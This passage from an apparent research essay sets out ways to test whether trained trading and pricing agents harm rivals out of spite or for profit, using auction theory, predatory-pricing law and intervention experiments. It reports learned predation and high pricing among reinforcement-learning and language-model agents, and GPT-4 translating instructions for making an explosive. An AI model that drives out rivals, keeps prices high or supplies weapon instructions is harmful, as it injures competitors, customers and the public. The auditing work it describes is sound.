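Selfish bidders bring in the same revenue in first-price and second-price auctions, a result known as revenue equivalence. Brandt and colleagues find that even slight spite makes the second-price auction bring in more, and that revenues are equal again only when bidders care about nothing but their rivals' losses. Morgan and colleagues prove the same ranking for any smooth distribution of values when λ is at most 1. They describe the revenue gap as decreasing in the spite weight, but their own formula gives a gap of zero at λ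 = 0, so this can't be right. With two bidders, the gap grows to 1/9 at λ = 1 and then shrinks. *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders* (Tang and Sandholm, 2012) presents an auction designed for spiteful bidders, in which the seller sometimes pays the losers when somebody else gets the item.

### English auctions

In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. Morgan and colleagues model this with a clock, and each bidder holds down a button until it wants to leave. When selfish bidders know their own values, the auction is equivalent to a sealed second-price auction because each bidder leaves when the price reaches its value.

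How long a spiteful bidder stays in depends on how many bidders remain. With three or more, a bidder that leaves does not set the price, so it has no reason to stay past its value. Once two remain, the next to leave sets the price the other pays, and each stays until the price reaches the bid it would make in a second-price auction.

With λ = 0.25, three bidders with values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 bid about 0.417, 0.583 and 0.833 in a sealed auction. In an English auction, the first leaves at 0.3 and the second at 0.583. The winner pays 0.583 in both, and the two auctions always raise the same revenue, but the weakest bidder overbids only in the sealed auction. Someone looking for spite in the logs of an English auction should therefore concentrate on the last two bidders.

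However, the theory predicts early departures less firmly than it predicts the bidding between the last two bidders. Morgan and colleagues note a continuum of equilibria in which bidders stay in after the price passes their values, even while three or more are active.

### Bidders with different spite weights

A trading agent may well meet rivals that are more or less spiteful than it is. Sharma and Sandholm analyse this case for two bidders, A and B, who know each other's spite weights. The bidding rules keep the same form, but each bidder's true weight gives way to what they call its expressed weight:

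$$\lambda_A^{e} = \lambda_A\,\frac{1-\lambda_B}{1-\lambda_A}.$$

If A has a true weight of 0.5, it bids as though its weight were 1 against a selfish rival, and as though it were 0.1 against a rival with a weight of 0.9. The second figure is lower because the very spiteful rival already bids so high that little of its surplus is left to destroy. In the example with the truthful rival, the agent's true weight of 0.25 becomes an expressed weight of 1/3, the same value the equilibrium formula gave for a bid of 0.6.

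Unequal spite can give the item to the bidder who values it less. In one of Sharma and Sandholm's first-price examples, A values the item at 0.9 and has a spite weight of 0.1, while B values it at 0.7 and has a spite weight of 0.7. A bids 0.46 and B wins with 0.53.

They also report that a large difference in spite can reverse the revenue ranking. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they calculate revenue of 0.63 in the first-price auction and 0.49 in the second-price auction. Those figures are too high because the calculation lets a bidder's chance of winning exceed one. After correcting this, the same bids bring in about 0.50 and 0.46. The ranking is still reversed, but the bids themselves are doubtful. In the first-price auction, the more spiteful bidder bids up to 0.90 against a rival that never bids above 0.50, so it could cut its highest bids to 0.50 and still win every time. In the second-price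 auction, the less spiteful bidder bids too little at low values, where it is certain to lose and could raise the winner's price without risk to itself. The formulas are more reliable when the two weights are close together, and then the second-price auction earns more, as before.

A bidder can also be spiteful towards just one competitor. Sharma and Sandholm let a bidder have a separate spite weight for each rival. In their English auction, the bidder stays in above its own value only while a rival it would overbid against is still active. An agent that drops out as soon as a particular firm leaves may be spiteful towards that firm alone.

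### Spite that costs nothing

Any positive λ, however small, is enough to make an agent harm its rival when doing so costs the agent nothing. For example, an agent that values the item at 0.5 and knows that its rival will bid 0.8 can bid 0.79 instead of 0.5, which raises the price the rival pays by 0.29.

Rivals may retaliate against spiteful overbidding. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* models bidders who know each other's values. The lower-value bidder overbids and the higher-value bidder responds by underbidding, which could leave the overbidder with an item it paid too much for. Brandt and colleagues find that telling spiteful bidders each other's values reduces revenue in second-price auctions and raises it in first-price ones.

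Aradhye and colleagues doubt that firms ever pay to hurt a competitor, since their shareholders would object, so their model allows only costless spite. That is reasonable for a company that answers to its owners. But a trained agent could have acquired any spite weight, so we need both models for agents.

To state their spite-free Nash equilibrium exactly, write $u_i(b)$ for agent $i$'s own payoff when everyone's bids are $b$. The bids are a spite-free equilibrium if no agent $i$ can change its own bid, turning $b$ into $b'$, so that either

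$$u_i(b') > u_i(b),$$

or

$$u_i(b') = u_i(b) \quad\text{and}\quad u_j(b') \le u_j(b) \text{ for every other } j,$$

with at least one of those last inequalities strict. The test applies after the fact, as if each agent could see all the bids and reconsider.

Truthful bids in a second-price auction fail this test because of overbids like the 0.79 above. The usual equilibrium of a first-price auction fails for a reason unrelated to spite. If two selfish bidders with values of 0.5 and 0.8 bid half their values, the price is 0.4, and the loser would have done better by bidding 0.41 and winning.

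Aradhye and colleagues use the term threshold mechanism for an auction that offers the item to one bidder after another at preset prices, called thresholds. Such an auction stops costless spite, but not spite strong enough that an agent will accept a loss to hurt a rival. Suppose the agent with a value of 0.5 comes first with a threshold of 0.6, and a rival with a value of 0.8 comes second with a threshold of 0.5. If the agent declines, the rival buys and gains 0.3. The agent can't change the rival's price, so it can hurt the rival only by buying the item first, at a loss of 0.1. An agent that harms others only when it is free will not do that, but an agent with λ above 1/3 will.

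The proof that no other single-item auction works starts with the winner's payment. If truthful bidding is an equilibrium and truthful bidders never lose money, a winner must pay the lowest bid with which it would still have won. If that amount varied with the other bids, at some combination of bids one agent could reduce another's payoff without affecting its own. So each agent's price must be constant. A similar argument shows that, apart from ties, the winner depends only on which agents have bid at least their own prices. When all of them have, the winner is first in the order. If that agent's bid falls below its price, the new winner is second, and so on.

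This protection reduces the seller's revenue. For two bidders with evenly spread values, by Aradhye and colleagues' formulas, the best thresholds are 0.625 for the first in line and 0.5 for the second. Average revenue is then 0.39, and the item goes unsold 31% of the time. A second-price auction with a minimum price of 0.5 would raise 0.42 from truthful bidders. With ten bidders, the best thresholds raise 0.74, against 0.82 for a second-price auction with no minimum. The loss disappears as the number of bidders grows, because one of them will almost certainly accept a price close to 1. Even so, a seller interested only in revenue has little reason to switch, because spiteful bidders pay it more in a second-price auction.

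Fixed prices do not always prevent spite when the seller has several different items. Suppose an agent wants only one of two items and values each at exactly its price. It gains nothing from either, so it can take the one that the next bidder would have bought at a profit. Aradhye and colleagues can rule this out when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the last. They have no complete solution for different items, such as the frequency bands in a spectrum auction.

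## Measuring what the harm costs the agent and whether it earns the cost back

An agent with a positive spite weight pays to hurt its rivals, so one way to look for spite is to work out what the agent could have earned and didn't. The comparison takes four steps:

1. Freeze the rivals' policies. The rivals still react to what the agent does, but they stop learning.
2. Find the agent's best response to those policies over the whole period studied.
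3. Run the agent against the frozen rivals many times, then put the best response in its place and repeat. The agent's shortfall is the extra profit that the best response earns. The rivals' loss is the extra profit that they earn when they face the best response instead of the agent.
4. Divide the shortfall by the rivals' loss. The result is the average price of harm, or what the agent paid for each dollar it took from its rivals.

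The tester has to freeze policies, not just replay recorded prices or bids. A recorded rival never runs out of money or closes, whatever the agent does, so any attempt to drain its budget would look like waste.

In the earlier example of the marketplace price war, a price of 40 dollars earns the agent 800 dollars a month and the small sellers 200. A price of 20 earns nobody anything, and a monopoly price of 60 earns the agent 1,600. Suppose the tester studies twelve months, and the small sellers either close for good after two months without a sale or have enough savings never to close.

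| Small sellers | Agent's prices | Agent's profit | Best response's profit | Shortfall | Rivals' loss | Price of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close after two months | 20 for two months, then 60 | 16,000 | 16,000 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Close after two months | 20 for four months, then 60 | 12,800 | 16,000 | 3,200 | 0 | Undefined |
| Never close | 20 for two months, then 40 | 8,000 | 9,600 | 1,600 | 400 | 4.00 |
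| Never close | 35 all year | 9,000 | 9,600 | 600 | 1,050 | 0.57 |

The agent that fights for two months and then charges 60 dollars is playing the best response. The table measures rivals' losses against that same best response, so it shows none, even though this strategy ruins the rivals. Compared with charging 40 dollars all year, the agent gains 6,400 dollars and the small sellers lose 2,400. This harm is instrumental, and only the comparison with the peaceful alternative reveals its size, so both comparisons are worth computing.

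The agent that fights for four months keeps selling at cost for two months after its rivals have closed. This forgoes 3,200 dollars and hurts nobody, which points to bad training rather than spite. The ratio is useless here, so a tester should also report the shortfall and the rivals' loss separately.

The agent that charges 35 dollars all year looks steadily spiteful, at 57 cents per dollar of harm. If it really acts on a spite weight of λ, it must prefer its own policy to the best response, which means that

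$$\lambda \times \text{rivals' loss} \;\ge\; \text{shortfall}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \lambda \;\ge\; \frac{\text{shortfall}}{\text{rivals' loss}}.$$

The average price of harm is therefore a lower bound on the spite weight, and it can be far below the actual weight, as it was for the overbid against a truthful rival. When the price is near 35 dollars, cutting it by another dollar costs the agent about 20 dollars a month and the small sellers about 15, so an agent that stops cutting at exactly 35 dollars has a spite weight of about 1.33.

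The best response is hard to find. A tester can train a new agent from scratch against the frozen rivals, or search through possible policies by brute force. Either method may miss the best policy, in which case the true shortfall is larger than the measured one, so a measured shortfall of zero does not prove that the agent gave up nothing.

### Rivals that keep learning

Suppose the small sellers learned from one price war to borrow and wait, and can now hold out for six months. If the agent keeps the war going until they close, it has six months left in which to earn 1,600 dollars a month. That totals 9,600 dollars, the same as it would have earned in peace. If the sellers hold out longer, the war loses money compared with peace, so a war that was a best response to their old policies is now a sacrifice.

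To judge why the agent acted as it did, the tester should use the rival policies the agent faced at the time. The tester could instead fix the rivals' learning rule, let their policies change, and search for the agent's best response. This is more realistic but takes much more compute, because the tester has to retrain the rivals for every candidate policy.

How much the choice matters depends on how strongly rivals respond. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) trained language-model agents to set prices against copies of themselves, in one run with credit for later profits and in another without. It then tested how the rival reacted when one firm visibly cut its price by 10%. For each dollar of the cut, the trained rivals lowered their prices by 0 cents in one run and 3 cents in the other, whereas a rival playing its best response would have lowered its price by about 40 cents. Holding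 these rivals' prices fixed would therefore change little. But if their owner retrained them after the cut, the 40-cent reaction would be a better guess, and the cut would win the agent fewer customers.

Replacing the rivals with simpler ones can also change how the agent behaves. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) describes a 14-billion-parameter language model that raised its price to about step 30 on a price grid when it faced a live rival. Against a rival that always charged the Nash equilibrium price, the same model averaged about step 6 in all four runs. A tester who substitutes a fixed opponent may therefore measure behaviour that never occurs in the real market.

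### The same question in antitrust law

Antitrust lawyers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Competition normally lowers prices, so courts need a way to identify low prices that make sense only as an attack on a competitor. In 1981 the economists Janusz Ordover and Robert Willig defined a firm's response to a rival as predatory if the firm sacrifices profit it could have earned with the rival still in business, in order to drive the rival out and collect monopoly profit afterwards. In the marketplace price war, the sacrifice is 1,600 dollars over two months and the recoupment is 8,000 dollars over the next ten.

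*Sacrifice tests for predation in a dynamic pricing model* (Besanko, Doraszelski and Kryukov, 2019) compares this definition with a later one by Luís Cabral and Michael Riordan. The two definitions make different assumptions about the rival's chances of survival. Suppose an agent spends 100 dollars on a price cut that wins it some loyal customers. These customers will bring in an extra 600 dollars if the agent's only rival leaves and nothing if the rival stays. The price cut raises the rival's chance of leaving from 20% to 25%.

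Cabral and Riordan hold the rival's chance of exit at 20%. The customers would then still be worth 120 dollars on average, more than the 100 dollars they cost, so the price cut is not predatory. Ordover and Willig assume that the rival is certain to stay, which makes the customers worth nothing and the whole 100 dollars a sacrifice. Cabral and Riordan's version seems fairer to the agent, which did not create the 20% chance and is entitled to plan for it.

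Besanko and colleagues apply both definitions to a market in which each firm's costs fall as it gains experience. In their example, costs drop by 25% every time a firm's experience doubles. A firm in this market chooses its price so that

$$\text{marginal revenue} - \text{cost} + A + \Upsilon B = 0.$$

Here $A$ is the future value to the firm of moving down its own learning curve, $B$ is the future value to the firm of stopping the rival from doing the same, and $\Upsilon$ is the chance that the rival makes the sale if the firm does not. Both $A$ and $B$ push the price down. A test based on short-run profit treats both as predatory. A narrower test, which Besanko and colleagues take from the economists Joseph Farrell and Michael Katz, treats only $B$ as predatory.

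For a trading agent, $B$ is instrumental harm, while $A$ is an ordinary investment that hurts the rival incidentally. A short-run test can't distinguish them. Besanko and colleagues point out that each definition of the profit the firm should have been maximising gives a different sacrifice test.

Werden (2006) favours a "no economic sense" test, under which conduct is exclusionary only if it would make no economic sense apart from its tendency to eliminate competition. *Competition And Monopoly*, a U.S. Department of Justice report that the department withdrew in 2009, explains how this can differ from a sacrifice test. Suppose a harmful action earns an agent 1 dollar apart from any effect on its rivals, and a gentler action would have earned 100 dollars. The agent has sacrificed 99 dollars, but the harmful action still made some economic sense, so it is acceptable under a common version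 of Werden's test, however much damage it did.

The department disliked that loophole. It also objected to the sacrifice test, because building a factory lowers this year's profit too, and because a firm may not have known about a more profitable option. Measuring profit over the full horizon resolves the first objection. The second is a bigger problem for trained agents than for firms, since an agent may never have tried the better action during training.

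Under the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), a plaintiff alleging predatory pricing must show that the defendant sacrificed money by pricing below an appropriate measure of its costs, and that it had a reasonable prospect of recouping its losses. The case concerned a price war over generic cigarettes. Liggett alleged that Brown & Williamson was selling below cost to force Liggett to raise its prices. The Court sided with Brown & Williamson.

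Brown & Williamson had only 11 to 12% of the cigarette market. If prices rose after the price war, its competitors would get most of the extra profit, so the market would have to generate about 9 dollars of extra profit for Brown & Williamson to recover each dollar it had spent. The same applies to a trading agent with several surviving rivals, so a tester should count only the agent's own share of the extra profit as recoupment.

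Under the opinion, even "an act of pure malice" against a competitor does not by itself break federal antitrust law. A firm that sacrifices money to hurt a rival, with no hope of getting it back, is therefore not liable. But the lack of recoupment is evidence of spite, because it rules out the most obvious selfish reason for the sacrifice.

European law has no recoupment requirement. The European Commission found that France Télécom had abused a dominant position by charging below-cost prices, and the European Court of Justice dismissed the company's appeal in *France Télécom SA v Commission of the European Communities* (2009). According to *ECJ clarifies test for predatory pricing*, a summary by the law firm CMS, the court held that the Commission need not show that a dominant company could recoup its losses. One reason is that a dominant firm can tighten its hold on a market when a competitor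 leaves, even if it never recovers the money. A dominant firm whose pricing agent sold below cost out of spite might therefore break the law in Europe but not in the United States.

An agent can also recoup its losses in a different market. Pietro Crocioni and Liliane Giardino-Karlinger argue in Antitrust Chronicle's *Predatory Pricing* (2022) that a dominant firm may lose money in one market to gain power in another. If an agent trades in several markets, its profits and losses across all of them need to be counted together, or its losses in one may look like spite.

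### Learned predation in Selten's pricing game

Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025), in *Algorithmic Predation*, looked for sacrifice and recoupment in agents that had learned to set prices by trial and error. They used a market model that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1965. Each firm has a demand level $D$ and a constant cost $c$ per unit. If it charges $p$, it sells $D - p$ units and earns $(p-c)(D-p)$. Customers then drift slowly towards the cheaper firms, so that next period

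$$D_{\text{next}} = D + \bar p - p,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average price. Pieroth and colleagues added an exit rule. A firm whose demand level falls below its unit cost leaves for good, and the remaining firms take over its customers.

Suppose one firm has a cost of 0.51 and charges 0.60, while two rivals with costs of 0.80 charge 0.85. All three start with a demand level of 1. The average price is 0.767, so the low-cost firm's demand level rises to 1.167 and each rival's falls to 0.917. If no firm changes its price, each rival's demand level falls to 0.75 after three periods, and both must leave the market. The low-cost firm earned 0.036 in the first period but could have earned 0.060 by charging 0.755, so it gave up 0.024 to take customers from its rivals.

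In the study by Pieroth and colleagues, three firms played for four periods. Two of them always had a cost of 0.80, and the third firm's cost varied over 60 values from 0.42 to 0.95. Each firm learned separately and was rewarded with its own profit. The study used two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and Reinforce. In half the runs the firms could see everyone's demand level, and in the other half they knew only which period it was. With five random seeds for each combination, there were 1,200 training runs.

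The researchers then compared each firm's policy with its best response. They froze the other two firms' policies, divided the firm's possible observations and prices into 32 steps, and searched for the policy that would have earned it the most. The search grows exponentially with the number of periods, which is why the game lasts only four. No firm fell short of its best response by more than 0.032, so the policies were close to a Nash equilibrium.

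That error is small for a firm with low costs, but it matters more for the two firms with costs of 0.80. When the third firm had low costs, their shortfall reached 0.010, which is also the most such a firm can earn in the opening period. They missed up to about half of what their best response would have earned. Pieroth and colleagues attribute the high percentage to the tiny profits, which is fair, but it leaves some doubt about how well the high-cost firms had learned to defend themselves.

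The outcome depended on the third firm's cost:

| Regime | Third firm's cost | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance | Lowest | It drove out both rivals |
| Predation | Low | It drove out one rival and shared the market with the other |
| Competition | Closer to the rivals' | All three firms stayed |
| Marginalization | Highest | The other two drove it out |

With a cost of 0.51, for example, the third firm learned to start with prices close to its cost. One rival had left the market by the third period, and the two remaining firms then raised their prices. Letting firms see each other's demand made no significant difference to these results.

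Predation did not always hurt customers. Their gains jumped at the boundaries where a firm first became able to drive out another, because the price war there was long and fierce. As the cost gap widened, the war got cheaper for the stronger firm and the period of high prices mattered more. Total welfare, the sum of the firms' profits and the customers' gains, also rose sometimes, partly because the firms that left were inefficient.

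The firms had no reason to value each other's losses, and the best-response comparison found no large sacrifice over the whole game. These policies are therefore good evidence that ordinary training on profit can produce instrumental harm. But someone testing for spite could mistake this harm for it if they saw only the first two periods, when a firm gave up money while its rivals shrank.

### A closer look at the predatory incentive

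Pieroth and colleagues measure predation with a formula that they base on Ordover and Willig's definition. As a benchmark, they take the profits each firm would earn in the equilibrium of the same game without exit. If $r_t$ is the firm's learned profit in period $t$, $r_t^{*}$ is its benchmark profit and $\tau$ is the period in which a rival first leaves, the firm's predatory incentive is

$$PI = -\sum_{t<\tau} \max(0,\; r_t^{*}-r_t) \;+\; \sum_{t\ge\tau} \max(0,\; r_t-r_t^{*}).$$

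The first sum is the sacrifice and the second is the recoupment. If no rival leaves, PI is zero. Pieroth and colleagues interpret a positive PI as a sign that driving the rival out was profitable compared with the benchmark.

But the maximum operators throw information away. If the firm earns more than the benchmark in some period before the exit, the formula ignores the gain. If it earns less than the benchmark in some period after the exit, the formula ignores the loss. The true change in total profit is

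$$\sum_t (r_t - r_t^{*}) = PI + \text{gains before the exit} - \text{losses after the exit}.$$

The sign can therefore be wrong. In the following examples, the benchmark is 10 in every period and the rival leaves in period 3.

| Profit in periods 1 to 4 | Sacrifice | Recoupment | PI | Change in total profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 16, 5 | 4 | 6 | +2 | −3 |
| 5, 14, 13, 10 | 5 | 3 | −2 | +2 |
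| 10, 10, 13, 12 | 0 | 5 | +5 | +5 |

The firm with profits of 6, 10, 16 and 5 has a positive PI, even though it would have earned more in the benchmark. The firm with profits of 5, 14, 13 and 10 earned more than it would have in the benchmark, despite a negative PI. The last firm sacrificed nothing and may have stood by while another firm drove the rival out. Something like this probably happened in the predation regime, where the surviving rival also had a positive PI.

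A simple alternative to the formula would be to report the difference in total profit and the sacrifice separately. The main finding would probably hold, because the firms' combined profits followed much the same pattern as their predatory incentives. However, the result could change sign in cases near the boundaries between regimes.

A bigger problem is that the benchmark changes the rivals' behaviour as well as the firm's own, because every firm prices less aggressively without exit. A firm in the real game cannot simply choose the benchmark profits, since its rivals might drive it out if it charged the higher benchmark price. A low price could therefore be pure self-defence and still count as a sacrifice. The best-response comparison avoids this problem because it measures only what the firm could have earned against the rivals it actually had.

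An American court would clear all of these policies because the U.S. Supreme Court requires a predatory price to be below cost, and the model does not let a firm charge less than its own unit cost. The Court accepted that prices above cost can sometimes exclude competitors, but thought judges could not control them without discouraging honest price cuts. The rule may be sensible for courts, but a tester who used it would miss every case of predation that Pieroth and colleagues found.

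### Where the comparison fails

Spite that costs the agent nothing, like the bid of 6 in the first auction example, leaves no shortfall. The tester can instead find all the best responses and see how harsh the agent's choice is among them. This helps only over many different auctions, because an agent without spite can also make a harsh choice in a single auction. In the example, the best responses run from 0 to 6, so even the truthful bid of 5 is near the harsh end.

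Some harm is profitable from the start, like the higher delivery rate that the agent agreed to on the marketplace. The best-response comparison correctly shows that the agent gave up nothing. But a spiteful agent would have agreed to the same increase, and its accounts would look identical. Slides from a U.S. Department of Justice hearing describe how some lawyers and judges went from treating a sacrifice as one sign of wrongdoing to requiring it in every case. Requiring a sacrifice as proof of spite would likewise miss every agent whose spite happened to be profitable.

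Failed predation can look like spite. Suppose the small sellers close after two months without a sale with probability 0.7 and otherwise never close. A price war then earns the agent an average of 13,600 dollars over the year, compared with 9,600 without one. But in the 30% of cases where the sellers never close, the agent earns only 8,000, and a tester who looked at just one such year would calculate a price of harm of 4.00. Averaging over many runs corrects this mistake, unless the agent trained against sellers who closed easily and now faces sellers who never do. In that case the tester should repeat the comparison against the training rivals.

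The agent's behavior after the price war is also evidence of its motive. An agent willing to pay 4 dollars per dollar of harm would still be undercutting the small sellers in the third month. If it raises its price straight back to 40 dollars when they refuse to close, it was more likely trying to take their market share.

Plain error is the hardest case because almost every trained agent falls a little short of its best response. A developer can check whether the errors consistently hurt rivals. In the marketplace with sellers who never close, prices of 35 and 45 dollars both earn the agent 750 a month, 50 less than its best price of 40. The lower price takes 87.50 from the small sellers, and the higher one gives them 112.50 more. If the developer trains twenty agents independently and their only problem is imprecise learning, some should end up on each side of 40. If all twenty charge 35,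 that needs another explanation, such as spite or a training method that pushes every price down.

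## Changing the rival's payoff while leaving the agent's own payoff alone

If twenty agents all charge 35 dollars, their accounts show only what the harm cost, which isn't enough to tell whether the agents are spiteful or badly trained. A tester can learn more by changing what the harm achieves and checking whether the agents still cause it.

### Two routes from a bid to a motive

An agent may overbid because it expects this to change the rival's later behaviour in a way that increases its own profit. A spiteful agent may also overbid simply because it wants the rival's final payoff to be low.

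*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws such routes as causal influence diagrams. Arrows run from causes to effects, with one node for the agent's decision and others for its utility and everything in between. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if influencing that variable is a means to more utility. The paper proves that a diagram allows such an incentive only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through the variable to utility.

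One of their examples is a system that recommends posts and earns its reward from clicks. It may have an incentive to change its users' opinions, because posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. If its designers instead reward it for clicks predicted by a separate model of its users' preferences, opinions no longer affect the reward and the incentive disappears.

In the diagram for an agent that wants only profit, arrows lead from its bid to the rival's budget, then to the rival's next bid, and then to the agent's profit. No arrow leads from the rival's final payoff to the agent's utility, so any fall in that payoff is a side effect. A spiteful agent's diagram has that arrow. However, the diagrams show only which incentives are possible. Everitt and colleagues say they do not help to compare the strength of two incentives, which a tester must do when the agent could gain utility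 both from profit and directly from the rival's loss.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* uses a similar idea to test for intention. An agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent once that other action was guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. In one example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob intended to get the money, because he would have no reason to start the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still start the fire if the car were sure to be destroyed anyway.

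Suppose a tester applies this test to the agents in the first auction example by guaranteeing that the rival will lose the same amount whatever the agents bid. The agent that overbids to drain the rival's budget no longer needs to, and neither does the spiteful agent. The agent that overbids for a rebate still does. The test therefore identifies incidental harm but doesn't distinguish instrumental harm from spite, because it classifies both as intended.

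An immediate refund has the same weakness. It stops both the budget-draining agent and the spiteful one, because the rival is no longer worse off. To tell them apart, the tester has to control when the rival gets its money back.

### A two-arm experiment

Take the earlier second-price auction, in which the agent values the item at 0.5 and bids 0.6 against a truthful rival whose value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Compared with a truthful bid, this costs the agent 0.005 on average and the rival 0.045. Now add a second auction tomorrow, with these assumptions:

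- The rival resells anything it wins today for its full value before tomorrow's auction. Each unit of profit it loses today therefore takes a unit off its budget.
- The agent values tomorrow's lot at more than the rival can afford to bid. It wins the lot in any case and pays the rival's bid.
- With probability 0.25, the rival bids its whole budget tomorrow. Otherwise it bids an amount that its budget doesn't limit.
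- The rival uses the same bidding rules throughout and knows nothing of the experiment. The agent knows the tester's plans and believes them.

Each unit removed from the rival's budget saves the agent 0.25 tomorrow on average. Today's overbid therefore saves the agent 0.25 × 0.045, or about 0.011, which is more than the 0.005 it costs. The rival fails to win tomorrow's lot whether or not the agent overbids today, so all of the rival's loss comes from today's auction.

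In arm one, the tester lends the rival the amount that the agent's overbid cost it, and collects the loan after the market closes. The rival bids tomorrow as if the agent had bid truthfully today, but it still ends up poorer. The tester has to use a loan because a gift would also erase the rival's final loss.

In arm two, the tester repays the rival's full loss from the overbid, but only after the market has closed. The rival is short of money the next day but ends up no poorer. This is a rival-payoff intervention, which changes what a rival earns while keeping the rival's behaviour and the agent's own payoff fixed. Arm one instead restores the rival's behaviour and leaves its loss in place.

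Let μ be the later profit that the agent takes into account for each unit off the rival's budget. This may be less than the true 0.25 if training gave the agent little credit for later profit. With λ as the spite weight, the agent's best bid today is

$$b = \frac{0.5+\mu+\lambda}{1+\mu+\lambda}.$$

Arm one removes μ from this formula and arm two removes λ. An immediate gift removes both.

| Agent | μ | λ | No intervention | Arm one: loan | Arm two: later repayment | Immediate gift |
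|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purely instrumental | 0.25 | 0 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
| Purely spiteful | 0 | 0.25 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Equal mixture | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.600 | 0.556 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| Fixed habit | – | – | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Spiteful and far-sighted | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.500 |

The purely spiteful agent ignores tomorrow's profit, perhaps because its training rewarded it for one auction at a time. A spiteful agent that does plan ahead bids 0.6 in both arms, and so does an agent with a fixed habit. The immediate gift distinguishes these two, because only the agent with the habit still bids 0.6 under it. An agent that overbids for a rebate also bids 0.6 in every column, so the tester must remove the rebate to identify it.

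Real bids are noisier. If an agent's bids have a standard deviation of 0.1, the tester needs about 16 auctions in each arm for an 80% chance of detecting a shift of 0.1. Detecting the mixture's shift of 0.044 with the same probability takes about 80 auctions in each arm.

A coarse bidding grid can also hide a mixture. Suppose the agent can bid only 0.5 or 0.6. With μ and λ both at 0.125, each route alone is worth about 0.0056 to the agent, which is more than the overbid costs, so the agent stays at 0.6 in both arms, like an agent with a fixed habit. With both at 0.08, each route alone is worth only 0.0036, which is less than the overbid costs, but the two together are worth more. The agent therefore overbids when both routes are open and drops to 0.5 in either arm. *The Reasons that Agents Act* describes a similar case in which a donor wants to help people, look good and get a tax deduction,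 but would keep the money if she could have only one of these.

The tester can also vary the size of the repayment. If the rival gets back only half of its loss, the purely spiteful agent bids 0.556. If the rival gets back twice its loss, and pays a matching charge whenever the agent bids below 0.5, then a bid that would have harmed the rival makes it richer instead. The spiteful agent should then bid 0.333, well below its own value, while the instrumental agent still bids 0.6.

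Repaying the rival double also helps with costless spite. An agent that is certain to lose can raise the rival's price for free. If the tester repays the rival's loss exactly, a spiteful agent gains nothing by bidding high but has no reason to bid lower either. Double repayment gives it a reason to bid lower, because a high bid now leaves the rival better off.

### When the agent cannot see the change

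Everitt and colleagues show that an optimal decision needs to respond to a variable only if arrows in the causal diagram lead from that variable to something useful that the agent observes. Many learned bidders observe little more than their own value and recent prices. If the tester arranges to repay the rival next week, these inputs don't change, so the agent still bids 0.6.

A bid of 0.6 in every column is evidence of habit only if the agent could observe the intervention and had learned what it meant. Otherwise, even an agent whose developer rewarded it for rivals' losses, and which learned to cause them efficiently, looks like one with a fixed habit.

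*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. By that standard, a frozen policy that can't observe the repayment is not an agent with respect to the repayment. The training process that produced it might still be one, since more training under the new rules could change the bid.

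Retraining the agent in each arm shows only what the reward and the market encourage. An agent rewarded with its own profit over both days should learn to bid 0.5 in arm one and 0.6 in arm two, but the original policy may have learned something else.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* discusses an example from CoinRun, a video game in which an agent should collect a coin. Researchers trained one agent with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Agents trained with coins in many places went to the coin. In a market where a rival's loss has always led to later profit, an agent might likewise learn to pursue the loss itself. Retraining in arm one could remove that tendency before anyone measured it.

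A developer could instead train the agent from the start with an input that indicates when the rival will get its money back, and vary that input at random. The agent would learn to use the input, and the tester could then try combinations the agent had not seen in training. This is a better experiment, but its result applies to the new agent and not necessarily to one already trading without that input.

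Language-model agents are easier to inform, because the tester can describe the repayment in the prompt. *The Reasons that Agents Act* reports tests of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user who feared a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told the user to call for help. When told that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 answered the question about aspirin. The change suggests that it had been trying to get the user to seek help.

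In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably revealed what the text was about, or changed how GPT-4 weighed being helpful against avoiding harm, so the refusal is weak evidence that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user.

A sentence about compensating a rival could similarly make an agent think about fairness, and an agent with no spite might then lower its bid. The tester needs a control prompt with a matching sentence about compensating someone whom the bid does not affect. The agent also has to believe that the repayment will happen, because otherwise arm two leaves its reason to overbid in place.

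### Cloning a market to provoke a reaction

Hieu Tran and Hong Yu's *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* describes an audit that could supply much of the machinery for such experiments, although it addresses a different problem. Prices may stay high because firms punish anyone who undercuts them, as in a cartel, or because the firms' programs happen to price high. While nobody undercuts, the two cases look the same. Tran and Yu therefore force somebody to do it:

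1. They copy a running market, including the agents' histories, their notes to themselves and the random seeds for everything still to come.
2. In the copy, they make one agent deviate for a single period, for example by cutting its price by 10%.
3. They let both markets continue and compare how the other agent behaves in each.

If both firms charge 1.81 and the tester forces one down to 1.63 in a copy of the market, a rival that matches the cut will charge 1.63 next period in the copy and 1.81 in the original. The two markets share random seeds, so almost any difference between them comes from the cut. The rival's reaction counts as punishment only if the cut is unprofitable and the reaction is larger than that of a firm maximising its current profit, which would match roughly 30 to 40% of the cut.

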